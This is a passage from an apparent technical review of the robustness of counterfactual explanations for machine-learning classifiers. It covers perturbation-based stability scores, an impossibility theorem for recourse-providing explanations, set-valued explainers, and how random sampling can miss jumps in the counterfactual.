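In the diabetes results, the ranges within one standard deviation of each average overlap heavily, but the difference between the averages can still be real, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The paper gives that number as 20 in the text and 50 in the table captions. If the standard deviations are across independent inputs, the difference of 0.12 is about 2.4 standard errors with 20 inputs and 3.8 with 50, so it is probably real. The difference on the news data is clearer, at 3.6 or 5.7 standard errors. For the maximum set distance on diabetes, the difference is only 1.3 or 2.1 standard errors, which chance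 could plausibly explain.

The spread of the distances matters more than the average to someone who wants to know how stable a particular explanation is. For Leofante and Potyka's explainer on the diabetes data, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average. Since distances cannot be negative, a few large ones probably account for much of the average.

More seriously, neither the paper nor its appendix states the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a movement of 0.21 is smaller or larger than the perturbation that caused it. The line search's tolerance of 0.1 adds to the uncertainty, because it is about as large as the average Euclidean movement of 0.09 on the diabetes dataset.

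The new explainer's counterfactuals were also closer to the inputs than DiCE's, which limits how far they can move. Dividing the average set distance by the distance from the input removes the new explainer's advantage on the diabetes data, where it scores 0.19 and DiCE scores 0.18. The advantage remains on the news data, at 0.33 against 0.48. This division favours explainers with distant counterfactuals, such as DiCE, but it suggests that on diabetes the new explainer may be more stable only because its counterfactuals are closer.

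The comparison was uneven in two other ways. Leofante and Potyka tuned their own explainer but ran DiCE with its default settings. DiCE also starts its search at random points, so its counterfactuals can change even when the input stays the same. Leofante and Potyka did not measure this variation by running DiCE on unchanged inputs.

Leofante and Potyka also tried leaving out the line search, so that the explainer returned the training examples themselves. The average set distance hardly changed on diabetes (0.22) and fell slightly on the news data (0.79), but the maximum rose on all three datasets in the table. They conclude that this version was still always more stable than DiCE, but in their tuning results its maximum on diabetes was 0.69, against 0.64 for DiCE.

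Running time limits how large such tests can be. On the news data, DiCE took about 339 seconds to explain one input, and the new explainer took 0.3 seconds. At DiCE's rate, explaining 50 inputs and three noisy copies of each would take about 19 hours.

### Fixed targets for abnormal values

Wang and colleagues obtained stable counterfactuals by using fixed targets taken from medical normal ranges. If the normal range for body mass index ends at 24.9, a patient with an index of 40 and a patient with an index of 40.1 both get a counterfactual value of 24.9. The method looks for every minimal set of abnormal values whose replacement changes the prediction, and returns one counterfactual for each set.

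Much of the stability follows from this design. When noise shifts the input slightly, the replaced features get exactly the same values as before, and the other features differ only by the noise. The counterfactuals can move farther only if the noise changes which features the method replaces. Good results therefore reflect the fixed targets more than the neural networks, and they depend on normal ranges that suit the task.

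Wang and colleagues tested three-layer networks with accuracies between 96% and 99%. One dataset was artificial, and the other two were medical, with ten measurements per person tested for hepatitis C and four per person tested for thyroid disease. They explained the networks' outputs for 100 artificial inputs and for all correctly classified patients in the medical test sets. The hepatitis data include only 75 patients, of whom about 22 would be in the test set.

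Wang and colleagues present the results in a chart with a short description, without giving numbers in the text. Their own method had the lowest inconsistency. Gradient search, DiCE and Growing Spheres, which samples random points at increasing distances from the input, did worst. Proto-CF did better than plain gradient search, but Wang and colleagues had given it the ends of the normal ranges as its prototype, so it also had a fixed target. A sixth explainer, Stable Neighbor Search, looks for counterfactuals that stay valid when the model changes. Its counterfactuals did not stay in similar places when the input was perturbed, which supports treating the two kinds of robustness separately.

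The three weakest explainers all involve random choices. The smallest of the four noise levels has a standard deviation of 0.0001, which shifts an input with ten features by only about 0.0003, so differences between random starting points could easily have a larger effect than the shift. The ranking is useful for choosing between these explainers as they normally run, but it does not show how much of the instability comes from changing the input.

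### Bayesian networks and images

The same problem affects a more recent set of scores, which includes results for image classifiers. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, used networks with a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each. Such a network predicts by averaging over random samples of the weights. Their explainer, PSCE, searches for a counterfactual that the sampled networks confidently and consistently put in the target class. It also uses a model of the data to keep the counterfactual realistic.

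The score they report is

$$\frac{\|c(x+\kappa) - c(x)\|^2}{\|c(x) - x\|^2}$$

where $c(x)$ is the counterfactual and $\kappa = 0.001$ is the shift. They ran each test five times on 100 inputs. The table shows some of the averages for Bayesian neural networks. BayesCF and Schut are two earlier explainers for such networks, and ROAR is designed for robustness to model changes.

| Explainer | German credit | Spambase | MNIST digits | Valid on MNIST |
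|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSCE | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 98% |
| BayesCF | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.02 | 68% |
| Schut | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 96% |
| Gradient search | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 47% |
| ROAR | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 53% |

Because the score uses squared distances, a value of 0.10 means that the counterfactual moved about a third as far as it lies from the input. On MNIST, a value near 1 means that it moved about as far as the length of the recommended change. At that value, if the recommended changes before and after the shift are equally long, they point about 60 degrees apart.

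A shift of 0.001 in each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 0.028, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of such a large difference. The explainers rely on random samples of the weights and can return different counterfactuals for the same image. Duell and Fan report no repeat runs on unchanged images, so their score may largely measure how much the explainers' results vary from run to run.

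The scores also included invalid counterfactuals, which made up more than half of the total for gradient search on MNIST. A low ratio can therefore be misleading without the validity figure. A second series used random networks, obtained by switching off neurons at random. There BayesCF had a better ratio than PSCE on breast cancer data (0.054 against 0.080), but only 79% of its counterfactuals were valid, compared with 97% for PSCE.

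PSCE had the lowest average ratio in nine of ten comparisons with the other two Bayesian explainers. One of the clearest differences was on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, where the ratio was 0.26 for PSCE, 1.02 for Schut and 1.19 for BayesCF. This fits the finding of Artelt and colleagues that realistic counterfactuals move less. However, the ratio divides by the squared distance between the counterfactual and the input, and Duell and Fan do not report that distance. Part of PSCE's advantage may therefore come from counterfactuals that are farther from the input.

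Another image study measured the randomness of the search. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) keeps the input image fixed and starts the search from 15 different examples of the target class. It measures the distance between images with a neural network that approximates how different they look to people. When the task was to turn a cat into a dog, the counterfactuals varied about a fifth as much as images of the target class typically do. The result was similar for turning an unsmiling face into a smiling one. The study supplies the kind of baseline that the Bayesian study lacks, although it does not test robustness to input changes.

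For language models, there seem to be no published measurements of how far a counterfactual moves after a small change to the input. *LExT* (2025), which evaluates explanations that language models write for medical questions, uses the term "counterfactual stability" for a different test. The evaluator rewrites the model's explanation so that it supports the opposite answer, then gives it back to the model with the question. The explanation passes if the model's answer flips. To apply the perturbation test to text, researchers would first have to decide which changes of wording are small and how to measure the distance between two texts.

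### Inputs with missing values

If an input has a missing value, someone has to estimate it before the explainer can run, so the explainer works from an input that differs from the true one. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) tested whether the recommended changes still work. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on four datasets with 4 to 11 features and took 100 test inputs from each dataset. They deleted one, two or three values per input at random and filled the gaps in three ways. They then ran ten explainers on the completed inputs and applied each recommended change to the true input.

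Günther and colleagues proposed that the same recommended change should work for everyone near the input. "Recourse validity", the share of changes that succeed, comes closer to this condition than a measure of how far the counterfactual moves.

Explainers designed for robustness, mostly to model changes, did better than the others when values were missing. Their median recourse validity was 0.856 with one missing value, compared with 0.713 for the others, and 0.703 with three missing values, compared with 0.589. Leofante and colleagues found both differences statistically significant, but their test probably overstates the certainty because many of the scores they compared came from the same inputs and networks.

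Results from the exact solver show why a margin helps. On data about the strength of concrete, when two missing values were estimated from similar examples, the changes recommended by its nearest counterfactuals worked for about 50% of inputs, the share expected when counterfactuals lie on a nearly straight boundary. A variant of the solver that guards against small changes in the network's weights reached 76%, while the average distance from the true input rose only from 0.24 to 0.26. Another robust explainer reached 95%, at an average distance of 0.70.

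How missing values were filled in could matter even more than the choice of explainer. On data from a power plant, the same variant of the solver succeeded for 61% of inputs when the missing values were estimated from similar examples, but for 26% when they were replaced with the average of each feature. With averages, eight of the explainers succeeded for between 23% and 35% of inputs, whether or not they were designed for robustness.

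These results do not show that the robust explainers would do well in a perturbation test, because even with a margin, the counterfactual can change sharply when the input changes slightly.

### Common findings and separate scores

Studies that measured how far counterfactuals move have consistently found that they tend to be more stable when something other than the input helps determine where they lie, such as a dense region of the data, a set of training examples, the end of a normal range or a model of realistic images. Explainers that search freely from random starting points usually did worse. In each study, however, the researchers who proposed the more stable approach also designed the comparison, which makes the agreement between studies weaker evidence.

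None of the four studies measured how much exact nearest counterfactuals move on a network with hidden layers. Artelt and colleagues used models without hidden layers, and the others used searches that can miss the nearest counterfactual. Their scores therefore cannot be used to separate instability caused by a network's decision boundary from instability caused by the search.

The scores are not directly comparable, even on the same dataset. On Spambase, Leofante and Potyka report 0.50 for their explainer, which is the average Manhattan distance between sets of counterfactuals after noise is added. Duell and Fan report 0.10 for PSCE, which is a ratio of squared distances after a shift of 0.001. Converting one score into the other would require the size of the noise in the first study and the distances from inputs to counterfactuals in the second, but neither paper gives the figure needed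 from it.

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, found that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in whether a counterfactual is achievable and how far the search has to go. Replacing only the final classifier changed the results. An explainer that looks stable on one network may therefore look less stable on another that is just as accurate, even if the same formula is used to measure both.

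*Robust to Which Model Change?* tests explainers against model changes under one protocol, with four datasets, five networks per dataset and eight kinds of change. It reports robustness together with validity, distance and the share of inputs that receive a counterfactual. A similar comparison for input changes would also need repeat runs on unchanged inputs, because random variation in the search may account for much of the movement in the existing scores.

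## When the decision boundary makes the counterfactual jump

An explainer that always finds the nearest counterfactual can still get a very poor stability score, because some decision boundaries make that counterfactual jump when the input changes slightly. Suppose a model with one input feature rejects every value strictly between −1 and 1 and accepts all others. The nearest counterfactual is 1 for an input of 0.01 and −1 for an input of −0.01. The counterfactuals are 2 apart and the inputs are 0.02 apart, a ratio of 100. This ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach 0 from opposite sides.

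The search found the nearest counterfactual for each input, so the jump is not a search error. It happens at 0, which is an equidistant input, meaning it has two nearest counterfactuals in different places.

Local instability depends heavily on how close an input is to a point where the counterfactual jumps. With uniform noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, 40% of the perturbed copies of the input 0.01 fall below 0. Each of these moves the counterfactual by 2, so the local instability is 0.8. For an input of 0.5, the local instability is 0 because no copies fall below 0.

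Leofante and Potyka give a version for any number of features. The model assigns one class to points less than $r$ from the origin and the other class to all other points, including those at exactly $r$, so that a nearest counterfactual exists. For a nonzero input $x$ inside this ball, the nearest counterfactual lies on the surface, straight outwards from the centre. The one for the mirror image $-x$ lies on the opposite side, $2r$ away from the first. For any $k$, one can choose $x$ so close to the centre that $x$ and $-x$ are less than $2r/k$ apart, which makes the distance between the counterfactuals more than $k$ times the distance between the inputs. An explainer that returns the nearest counterfactual is therefore not $(\epsilon,k)$-robust for any $\epsilon$ and $k$. The argument also works for Manhattan distance and other common distances, which give the ball a different shape.

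With two or more features, the counterfactual can move a long way even if the input does not cross the centre. When the input is at a distance $s$ from the centre, a small sideways shift in the input moves the counterfactual $r/s$ times as far. If $s$ is a tenth of the radius $r$, the counterfactual moves 10 times as far as the input.

Neither example shows that large jumps are common. If inputs are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional ball, half of them lie more than 0.93 radii from the centre, where the ratio for small shifts is at most 1.07. Only one in ten billion lies within a tenth of a radius of the centre. But if a model rejects everything between two parallel flat boundaries, the inputs equidistant from both fill the plane halfway between them, and adding features does not make inputs near that plane rarer.

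### How large a jump can be

The general bound from Artelt and colleagues limits the movement of the nearest counterfactual to $2\epsilon + 2\|x-c\|$, and the interval example nearly reaches this limit. For the input 0.01 and its copy −0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.99 = 2.02, and the counterfactual moves by 2. For an input of 0.02 and a copy at 0, the bound is 2, and the counterfactual moves by exactly 2 if the solver breaks the tie at 0 by choosing −1. Therefore, no smaller bound of this form can hold for every classifier.

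The bound also holds if the copy changes class and the tester reverses the target. The original input is then a counterfactual for the copy, at most $\epsilon$ away, so the two nearest counterfactuals are at most $2\epsilon + \|x-c\|$ apart.

The largest jumps are therefore possible for people far from the decision boundary. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least £42,000 or owes at most £5,000. An applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £7,000 misses both conditions by £2,000. With £100 more income, the nearest counterfactual is to earn £42,000. With £100 less, it is to owe £5,000. The two counterfactuals are 2.9 apart (in thousands of pounds), which is 14.5 times the difference between the inputs. For an applicant who misses both conditions by only £100, the jump is just 0.14.

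### The impossibility theorem

Returning a counterfactual other than the nearest one does not always avoid the jump. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models, no choice of counterfactual avoids it if the explanation has to point to something the person can achieve.

Their theorem is about attributions, in the broad sense of any method that returns one number per feature. A recommended change such as "income +2, debt −4" has this form, so the theorem covers counterfactuals too. Let $\delta$ be the farthest a person can move from their input $x$. An explanation $\varphi(x)$ is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a satisfactory point lies within reach, it points towards one:

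$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some satisfactory } y \text{ within reach}$$

Only the direction of the explanation matters, and any explanation is acceptable if no satisfactory point is within reach. The nearest counterfactual always meets this requirement, because if the person can reach any counterfactual within $\delta$, they can reach the nearest one.

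Robustness here means that $\varphi$ is continuous, so a small enough shift in the input changes the explanation as little as one likes. This is weaker than a bound on the ratio. The condition is the same whether one compares recommended changes or counterfactual points, because the two differ only by the input.

The theorem holds for every $\delta > 0$ and every threshold of satisfaction, under these conditions:

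- Whether a change satisfies the person depends only on the model's outputs before and after it.
- There are two outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ such that going from $z_1$ to $z_2$ satisfies the person and staying at $z_1$ does not.
- The person can change all features freely, or at most a fixed number of them, or can move only in certain directions.
- The input space contains a straight segment longer than $\delta$ along which the person is free to move.

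There is then a continuous model for which no explanation method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The interval shows how the proof works. Suppose the model gives x the score $|x| - 1$ and accepts scores of at least 0, and people can move by at most 1.2. Someone at 0.5 can reach 1 but not −1, so the recommended change must be positive. Someone at −0.5 can reach only −1, so it must be negative. If the recommended change varies continuously with x, it must be 0 somewhere in between. But everyone in between is rejected and can reach 1 or −1, so a recommended change of 0 is not allowed. The general proof places a similar score function, flat in the middle and higher on both sides, along the segment.

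The same conflict arises with a function as simple as $x^2$ when a person wants to raise their score by a set amount, so adding one squared feature to a linear model can be enough to cause it. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most models used in practice, including neural networks.

The theorem rules out stable explanations only when there is a limit on how far people can move. If they could move by 2, the explainer could send everyone in the interval to −1. The recommended changes would be continuous, but someone at 0.9 would have to move by 1.9 instead of 0.1. For any larger limit, stability becomes impossible again if the interval is wide enough.

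Methods that are always continuous fail in the opposite way. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input. For $x^2$ it returns $2x$, which is 0 at $x = 0$, even though moving in either direction from there would raise the score. Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in a program that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave every pixel the same weight. Changing every pixel equally would not have changed the contrast, but darkening the background would have worked. Fokkema and colleagues recommend putting advice that works ahead of continuity when the two conflict.

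### Models without the conflict

In binary classification without constraints, the nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance is unique and continuous if the model's score is continuous and the accepted inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Linear models meet these conditions, as do models with concave scores more generally. Fokkema and colleagues note that convexity is also necessary for the nearest counterfactual to be unique everywhere, so if the score is continuous but the accepted set is not convex, some inputs have more than one nearest counterfactual.

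If the lender accepts anyone with either a high income or a low debt, the set of accepted applicants is not convex. If the lender required both, the set would be convex, and every applicant who misses both conditions would have the same nearest counterfactual, an income of £42,000 and a debt of £5,000. When the set is convex, perturbing the input never moves the counterfactual farther than it moves the input.

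Linear models lose this protection under some other distances. Suppose a lender subtracts debt from income and compares the result with a threshold. An applicant who falls £5,000 short can earn £5,000 more, owe £5,000 less or cover the shortfall with a mix of both, and under Manhattan distance these changes are all the same size. Every rejected applicant therefore has more than one nearest counterfactual, so the explainer's stability depends on how it breaks ties.

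Continuity is also not enough for a good score. One of the models for which Fokkema and colleagues prove continuity has the output $e^{b\|x\|}$, with the origin excluded from the input space. Suppose a person wants to double that output. The best change is to move straight away from the origin by $\ln 2 / b$. For $b = 1$ and one feature, someone at 0.01 has to add 0.69 and someone at −0.01 has to subtract 0.69. The recommended change is a continuous function of the input only because 0 is excluded, and a perturbation test that compared these two people would still find that their recommended changes differ by about 69 times as much as their inputs.

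Fokkema and colleagues identify exactly which models allow a continuous explanation when a person can change only one feature. Roughly, they are the models for which everyone who needs a change can be assigned a feature and a direction that work for them, without groups with different assignments ever touching. The interval fails this condition because the group that goes left and the group that goes right meet in the middle.

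In unconstrained classification, equidistant inputs have measure zero, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one. They still affect a perturbation test, because perturbing any input near one can make its counterfactual jump. If inputs are spread evenly over the interval, 5% of them lie within 0.05 of the middle, and a shift of that size can make their counterfactuals jump.

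### Returning several counterfactuals

If the explainer returned both −1 and 1, two people on either side of the middle would see the same options. Fokkema and colleagues suggest sets of explanations as a way around their theorem, and Leofante and Potyka worked out what such sets can guarantee. Their exhaustive explainer returns every counterfactual that is at most a tolerance $t$ farther away than the nearest:

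$$E_t(x) = \{\,c : M(c) \neq M(x),\; d(x,c) \le \mathrm{cfd}(x) + t\,\}$$

With a tolerance of 0.1, the set for 0.01 runs from −1.08 to −1 and from 1 to 1.1. For −0.01 it runs from −1.1 to −1 and from 1 to 1.08. The maximum set distance between them is 0.02, so the ratio falls from 100 to 1.

The improvement does not extend to every input. At 0.05, the set still contains −1, which is exactly 0.1 farther away than 1. At 0.051, the set no longer contains −1, so the maximum set distance is 1 and the ratio is 1,000. Leofante and Potyka acknowledge that an arbitrarily small step can always remove counterfactuals at the edge of the tolerance, so even the exhaustive explainer is not $(\epsilon,k)$-robust.

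They therefore define a weaker property. An explainer is *weakly $\epsilon$-robust* if, for any two inputs of the same class less than $\epsilon$ apart, each nearest counterfactual it returns for one input also appears in the set for the other. The exhaustive explainer has this property for inputs less than $t/2$ apart. The proof relies on a fact from the discussion of fairness, here as a lemma for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality:

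$$\mathrm{cfd}(x_1) \le d(x_1,x_2) + \mathrm{cfd}(x_2)$$

Let $c_1$ be a nearest counterfactual of $x_1$. Its distance from $x_2$ is at most $d(x_1,x_2) + \mathrm{cfd}(x_1)$, and by the lemma this is at most $2\,d(x_1,x_2) + \mathrm{cfd}(x_2)$. If the inputs are less than $t/2$ apart, this bound is below $\mathrm{cfd}(x_2) + t$, so the set for $x_2$ contains $c_1$. Any other counterfactual that is closer than the limit by $s$ stays in the set for any shift smaller than $s/2$ that keeps the class.

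A person who has started working towards their best option will therefore still have it on the list after a small change in their circumstances. The options that demand the most disappear first.

The drawback is that the list of counterfactuals can be very long. It is usually infinite with continuous features, and it can grow exponentially with the number of discrete features. Suppose an applicant has answered "no" to 20 questions and the model accepts anyone with at least ten "yes" answers. Even with a tolerance of 0, the list would contain 184,756 counterfactuals. The proof does not cover the practical explainer that Leofante and Potyka tested, which returned at most five counterfactuals.

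Describing the advice differently sometimes makes a list unnecessary. Fokkema and colleagues suggest transforming the features so that the model is linear in them, then giving the explanation in terms of the new features. In the interval, "move to a distance of 1 from zero" is the same advice on both sides. For the profile pictures, the advice would be "increase the contrast". Someone still has to find such features, and the person receiving the advice has to know how to act on them.

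### Scoring the cost instead of the location

Xu and Wu change the score and leave the explainer as it is. They argue that it is hard to blame an explainer for a jump that the shape of the boundary causes. They call their weighted measure of the counterfactual's movement *strong robust compatibility* (SRC). Their *weak robust compatibility* (WRC) instead measures how much the counterfactual's distance from the input changes. With $c(x)$ for the counterfactual of $x$, the two scores are

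$$\mathrm{SRC}(x) = \int_{B(x,r)} d\big(c(x),c(y)\big)\,\varphi\big(d(x,y)\big)\,dy$$

$$\mathrm{WRC}(x) = \int_{B(x,r)} \big|\,d(x,c(x)) - d(y,c(y))\,\big|\,\varphi\big(d(x,y)\big)\,dy$$

Here $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around the input and $\varphi$ is a weight that falls with distance. For the inputs 0.01 and −0.01, the strong version measures a movement of 2, while the weak version measures 0 because both people have to move by 0.99.

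In practice, Xu and Wu replace the integral with a sum over $k$ random points in the ball and use the weight $1/(d + 10^{-6})$. They also propose an algorithm for finding more robust counterfactuals. If the weak score of an input is above a threshold, the algorithm replaces the input with a random one nearby and tries again, up to 30 times. It returns the counterfactual of the first input whose score is below the threshold, or nothing if it finds no such input.

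The algorithm was tested with DiCE and Proto-CF on three-layer networks, using 100 inputs from each dataset. One of the datasets, HELOC, contains data on home equity loans. The table shows the averages, measured in Manhattan distance, without and with the algorithm.

| Dataset | DiCE: weak score | DiCE: cost | Proto-CF: weak score | Proto-CF: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 2.73 → 1.37 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
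| German credit | 1.35 → 0.92 | 1.28 → 1.37 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.46 → 0.45 |
| Adult census | 2.71 → 1.67 | 0.32 → 0.37 | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| COMPAS | 3.29 → 1.17 | 1.48 → 1.42 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

The score fell in every case, but the procedure partly guarantees this because the algorithm only returns counterfactuals for inputs that score below a threshold, which was 1.8 for DiCE on HELOC. The results do not include the number of inputs that never scored below the threshold.

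The lower score also applies only to the replacement input. The neighbourhood around the real input of the person who asked is as unstable as before. The counterfactual remains usable, but the recommended change has to start from that real input.

The replacement is too close to the original to explain the rise in cost on HELOC. The radius was $10^{-5}$ times the number of features, so with 25 features, 30 replacements could move the input by at most 0.0075. By the lemma above, the distance to the nearest counterfactual could not change by more than that, yet the average cost rose by 0.10. Randomness in DiCE's search and the loss of inputs that never passed are more likely causes.

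### What the cost score can detect

Because of the same lemma, the weak score cannot detect the jumps this section began with, a consequence that Xu and Wu do not draw. Applying the lemma in both directions gives

$$|\,\mathrm{cfd}(x) - \mathrm{cfd}(y)\,| \le d(x,y)$$

for inputs of the same class. If $x$ and $y$ have different classes, each is a counterfactual for the other, so both counterfactual distances lie between 0 and $d(x,y)$ and the inequality still holds. Dividing by $d(x,y)$, which is what a weight of $1/d$ does, makes every term at most 1. An exact solver with $k$ sampled neighbours can therefore never score above $k$, whatever the classifier. Because Xu and Wu do not report $k$, it is impossible to say whether DiCE's 2.73 exceeds that limit.

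In the interval, the weak score even ranks the inputs the wrong way round for anyone interested in stable advice:

| Two inputs | Movement of the counterfactual / shift | Change in cost / shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and −0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.03 and −0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 and 0.52 | 0 | 1 |

The third pair receives the same counterfactual, but its term is the highest possible because one person is closer to that counterfactual than the other.

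A term above 1 is useful because it shows that the explainer missed a closer counterfactual. The two loan applicants in the first section had incomes £500 apart, and their counterfactuals were 4.5 and 9.5 away from them respectively, so the term is about 10. But the first applicant's counterfactual is 4.3 away from the second applicant, so the explainer should have given the second applicant that one or a closer one.

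This suggests checking any two inputs of the same class that have a large jump between them by swapping their counterfactuals. If either input is closer to the other's counterfactual than to its own, the search missed a closer counterfactual. If neither is, the boundary may be the cause of the jump. For the lender who accepts either condition, the applicant with £100 more income is 1.9 from their own counterfactual and 2.01 from the other applicant's, so swapping would move their counterfactual further away. The check cannot prove that a search is exact, because an explainer that gives every input the same distant counterfactual also passes.

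Testers can therefore use the weak score to check whether approximate explainers give similar people counterfactuals that take similar effort to reach. To check for conflicting advice, they have to measure where the counterfactuals are.

Xu and Wu also prove that the trained classifier's average weak score approaches that of the best possible classifier as its error approaches the minimum. They assume that the boundary is the graph of a smooth function, so the last feature has exactly one boundary value for each combination of the other features. This assumption excludes the ball, whose surface can have two such values for the same combination. They leave more general boundaries as an open problem.

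### Smoother models

If the classifier causes the jumps, a tester might hope that a smoother classifier would remove them. For feature attributions there is good evidence that smoothness helps. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, define the *astuteness* of an explainer $\varphi$ as the probability that two inputs within a radius $r$ receive explanations that differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs:

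$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\big[\,d(\varphi(x),\varphi(x')) \le \lambda\, d(x,x') \;\big|\; d(x,x') \le r\,\big]$$

Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the shift in the input within that radius. They prove that SHAP then has an astuteness of 1 for $\lambda = 2\sqrt{n}\,L$, where $n$ is the number of features and distance is Euclidean. With 16 features and $L = 0.5$, for example, SHAP attributions change by at most four times the shift. They prove the same limit for methods that remove one feature at a time, and half that limit for RISE, which averages the model's output over random subsets of features. They also prove versions of the SHAP and feature-removal results for models that are smooth only with a certain probability.

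Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a strong constraint on $L$, a weak one or none. The stronger the constraint, the smaller the $\lambda$ at which astuteness reached 1. Scale may explain part of this, because dividing a model's output by ten also divides $L$ and the SHAP attributions by ten, which raises the astuteness at a given $\lambda$.

The result does not carry over to counterfactuals, which these experiments did not include. Dividing both the score and the acceptance threshold by ten leaves every decision the same, so the nearest counterfactuals do not change. Fokkema and colleagues use the score $\|x\| - 1$ for a disc of rejected inputs. This score never changes faster than the input does, but the nearest counterfactual still jumps at the centre. The jump depends on the shape of the boundary, and a smooth score can have a boundary that surrounds the rejected inputs.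 Training with a constraint on $L$ might still produce simpler boundaries in practice, which would be worth testing.

Khan and colleagues mention a similar exception among attribution methods. LIME for tabular data can sort feature values into bins before explaining a prediction, so two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can receive completely different explanations, no matter how smooth the model is.

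### Boundary distance in models of similar accuracy

The general bound allows larger jumps where the boundary is farther away. Gemou and colleagues measured this distance when they compared similarly accurate models. Each model consisted of a pretrained encoder and a linear classifier trained on the encoder's outputs, called embeddings. The researchers searched for counterfactuals among the embeddings, using the same maximum distance and number of steps for each search.

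On MNIST, two models whose accuracy differed by one percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the search changed the prediction. On film reviews, two language models with nearly the same accuracy differed by 19 points on this measure. When Gemou and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and varied only the strength of a penalty on the classifier's weights, the average distance to the boundary changed but accuracy barely did. The search succeeded less often when the distance was greater. Distance to the boundary predicted success much better than accuracy did, and combining it with the distance to nearby examples of the target class improved the prediction further.

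They did not perturb the inputs, so these results show how far a counterfactual could jump, but not how often it does. In their two-class models, the nearest counterfactual cannot jump within the embedding space, because the classifier is linear and its boundary there is straight.

With the ten digits of MNIST, the decision boundary can make the counterfactual jump. The embeddings that the classifier labels as a 9 form a convex set, but the embeddings of all the other digits combined do not, so a 9 can be equally close to becoming a 4 and a 7. Fixing the target class removes this source of jumps, because the embeddings labelled as a 4 also form a convex set. In the original pixels, fixing the target may not be enough, because the encoder can bend the boundary between two classes so that an input has two equally close counterfactuals in the same target class.

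## When the score misses instability or reports it wrongly

A jump in the counterfactual affects a stability score only if at least one perturbed copy lands on the far side of it. If none does, the score underestimates the instability. The score can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the decision boundary, such as the number of features, an explainer whose output hardly depends on the input, or randomness in the search.

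### Jumps that random sampling misses

The model in the earlier example rejects every value strictly between −1 and 1. For an input of 0.05 the nearest counterfactual is 1, but for any copy below 0 it is −1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a 0.6% chance of taking a copy below 0, which is 2.5 standard deviations away. With thirty copies, there is an 83% chance that none falls below 0, and the tester then reports a movement of exactly zero. The true expected movement is 2 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.012. If even one copy falls below 0, the average is at least 0.067, more than five times too high, so thirty copies cannot give a figure close to the true one.

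Adding copies lowers the chance of missing the jump only slowly. With three copies per input, the number Leofante and Potyka used, that chance is 98%. A tester needs 481 copies per input to have a 95% chance of seeing the jump at least once.

Averaging over a whole dataset is more reliable. If the inputs lie evenly across the interval, about 0.8% of all copies cross the middle, so 1,000 inputs with one copy each would produce about eight jumps and an average movement of about 0.016. But halving the noise also halves this average, because half as many jumps occur, though each is still 2 long. A dataset average that shrinks in proportion to the noise is therefore no evidence that the explanations change gradually. If the largest movements shrink too, that is evidence of gradual change, because they would stay at 2 if the counterfactual jumped.

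The local Lipschitz estimate is very different for the same input. Within a radius of 0.1, the neighbours just below 0 have the largest ratios, which approach 2/0.05 = 40. In one dimension, random sampling is enough to find large ratios. A quarter of the neighbourhood lies below 0, so 30 uniform draws have only a 0.02% chance of missing that region, and the largest ratio they find is typically about 35. Much of the difference between the scores of 0 and 35 comes from where the tester draws the copies.

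Uniform draws from a ball become less likely to detect instability as the number of features grows. Suppose the model rejects everything between two parallel flat boundaries, and the input again lies 0.05 from the plane halfway between them. In ten dimensions, 4% of a ball of radius 0.1 lies beyond that plane, and 30 draws all miss that region 29% of the time. In 100 dimensions, the share falls to about one in 26 million. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per feature still crosses the plane with a probability of 0.6%, because only movement perpendicular to the plane matters. But in 100 dimensions, the noisy copies typically lie 0.2 from the input, twice the ball's radius.

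Sampling remains common all the same. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, approximates maximum sensitivity by drawing uniform noise.

A worst-case search computes explanations for promising neighbours, so it needs a way to identify them. In the interval, the ratio is 0 for every neighbour above 0, so it does not indicate when a jump is near. *SAFARI* (2022) proposes two searches for explanations of deep learning models. One is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best perturbations found so far. The other is subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a chain of more frequent ones. The paper attributes their efficiency to specially designed measures of progress and to extra information that defines the intermediate steps.

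For counterfactuals, a natural measure of progress is how much farther the runner-up is from the input than the nearest counterfactual, where the runner-up is the nearest one in a different place. For the input 0.05, the distances are 0.95 and 1.05, so the gap is 0.1. A shift of length $t$ changes either distance by at most $t$, so the runner-up cannot become the nearer one until the shift reaches half the gap, here 0.05. Subset simulation could first look for copies with a gap below 0.06 (16% of all copies), then among those for a gap below 0.02 (14%), and then among those for a gap below 0 (27%). Multiplying the three shares gives 0.6%. A few dozen copies are enough to observe each step.

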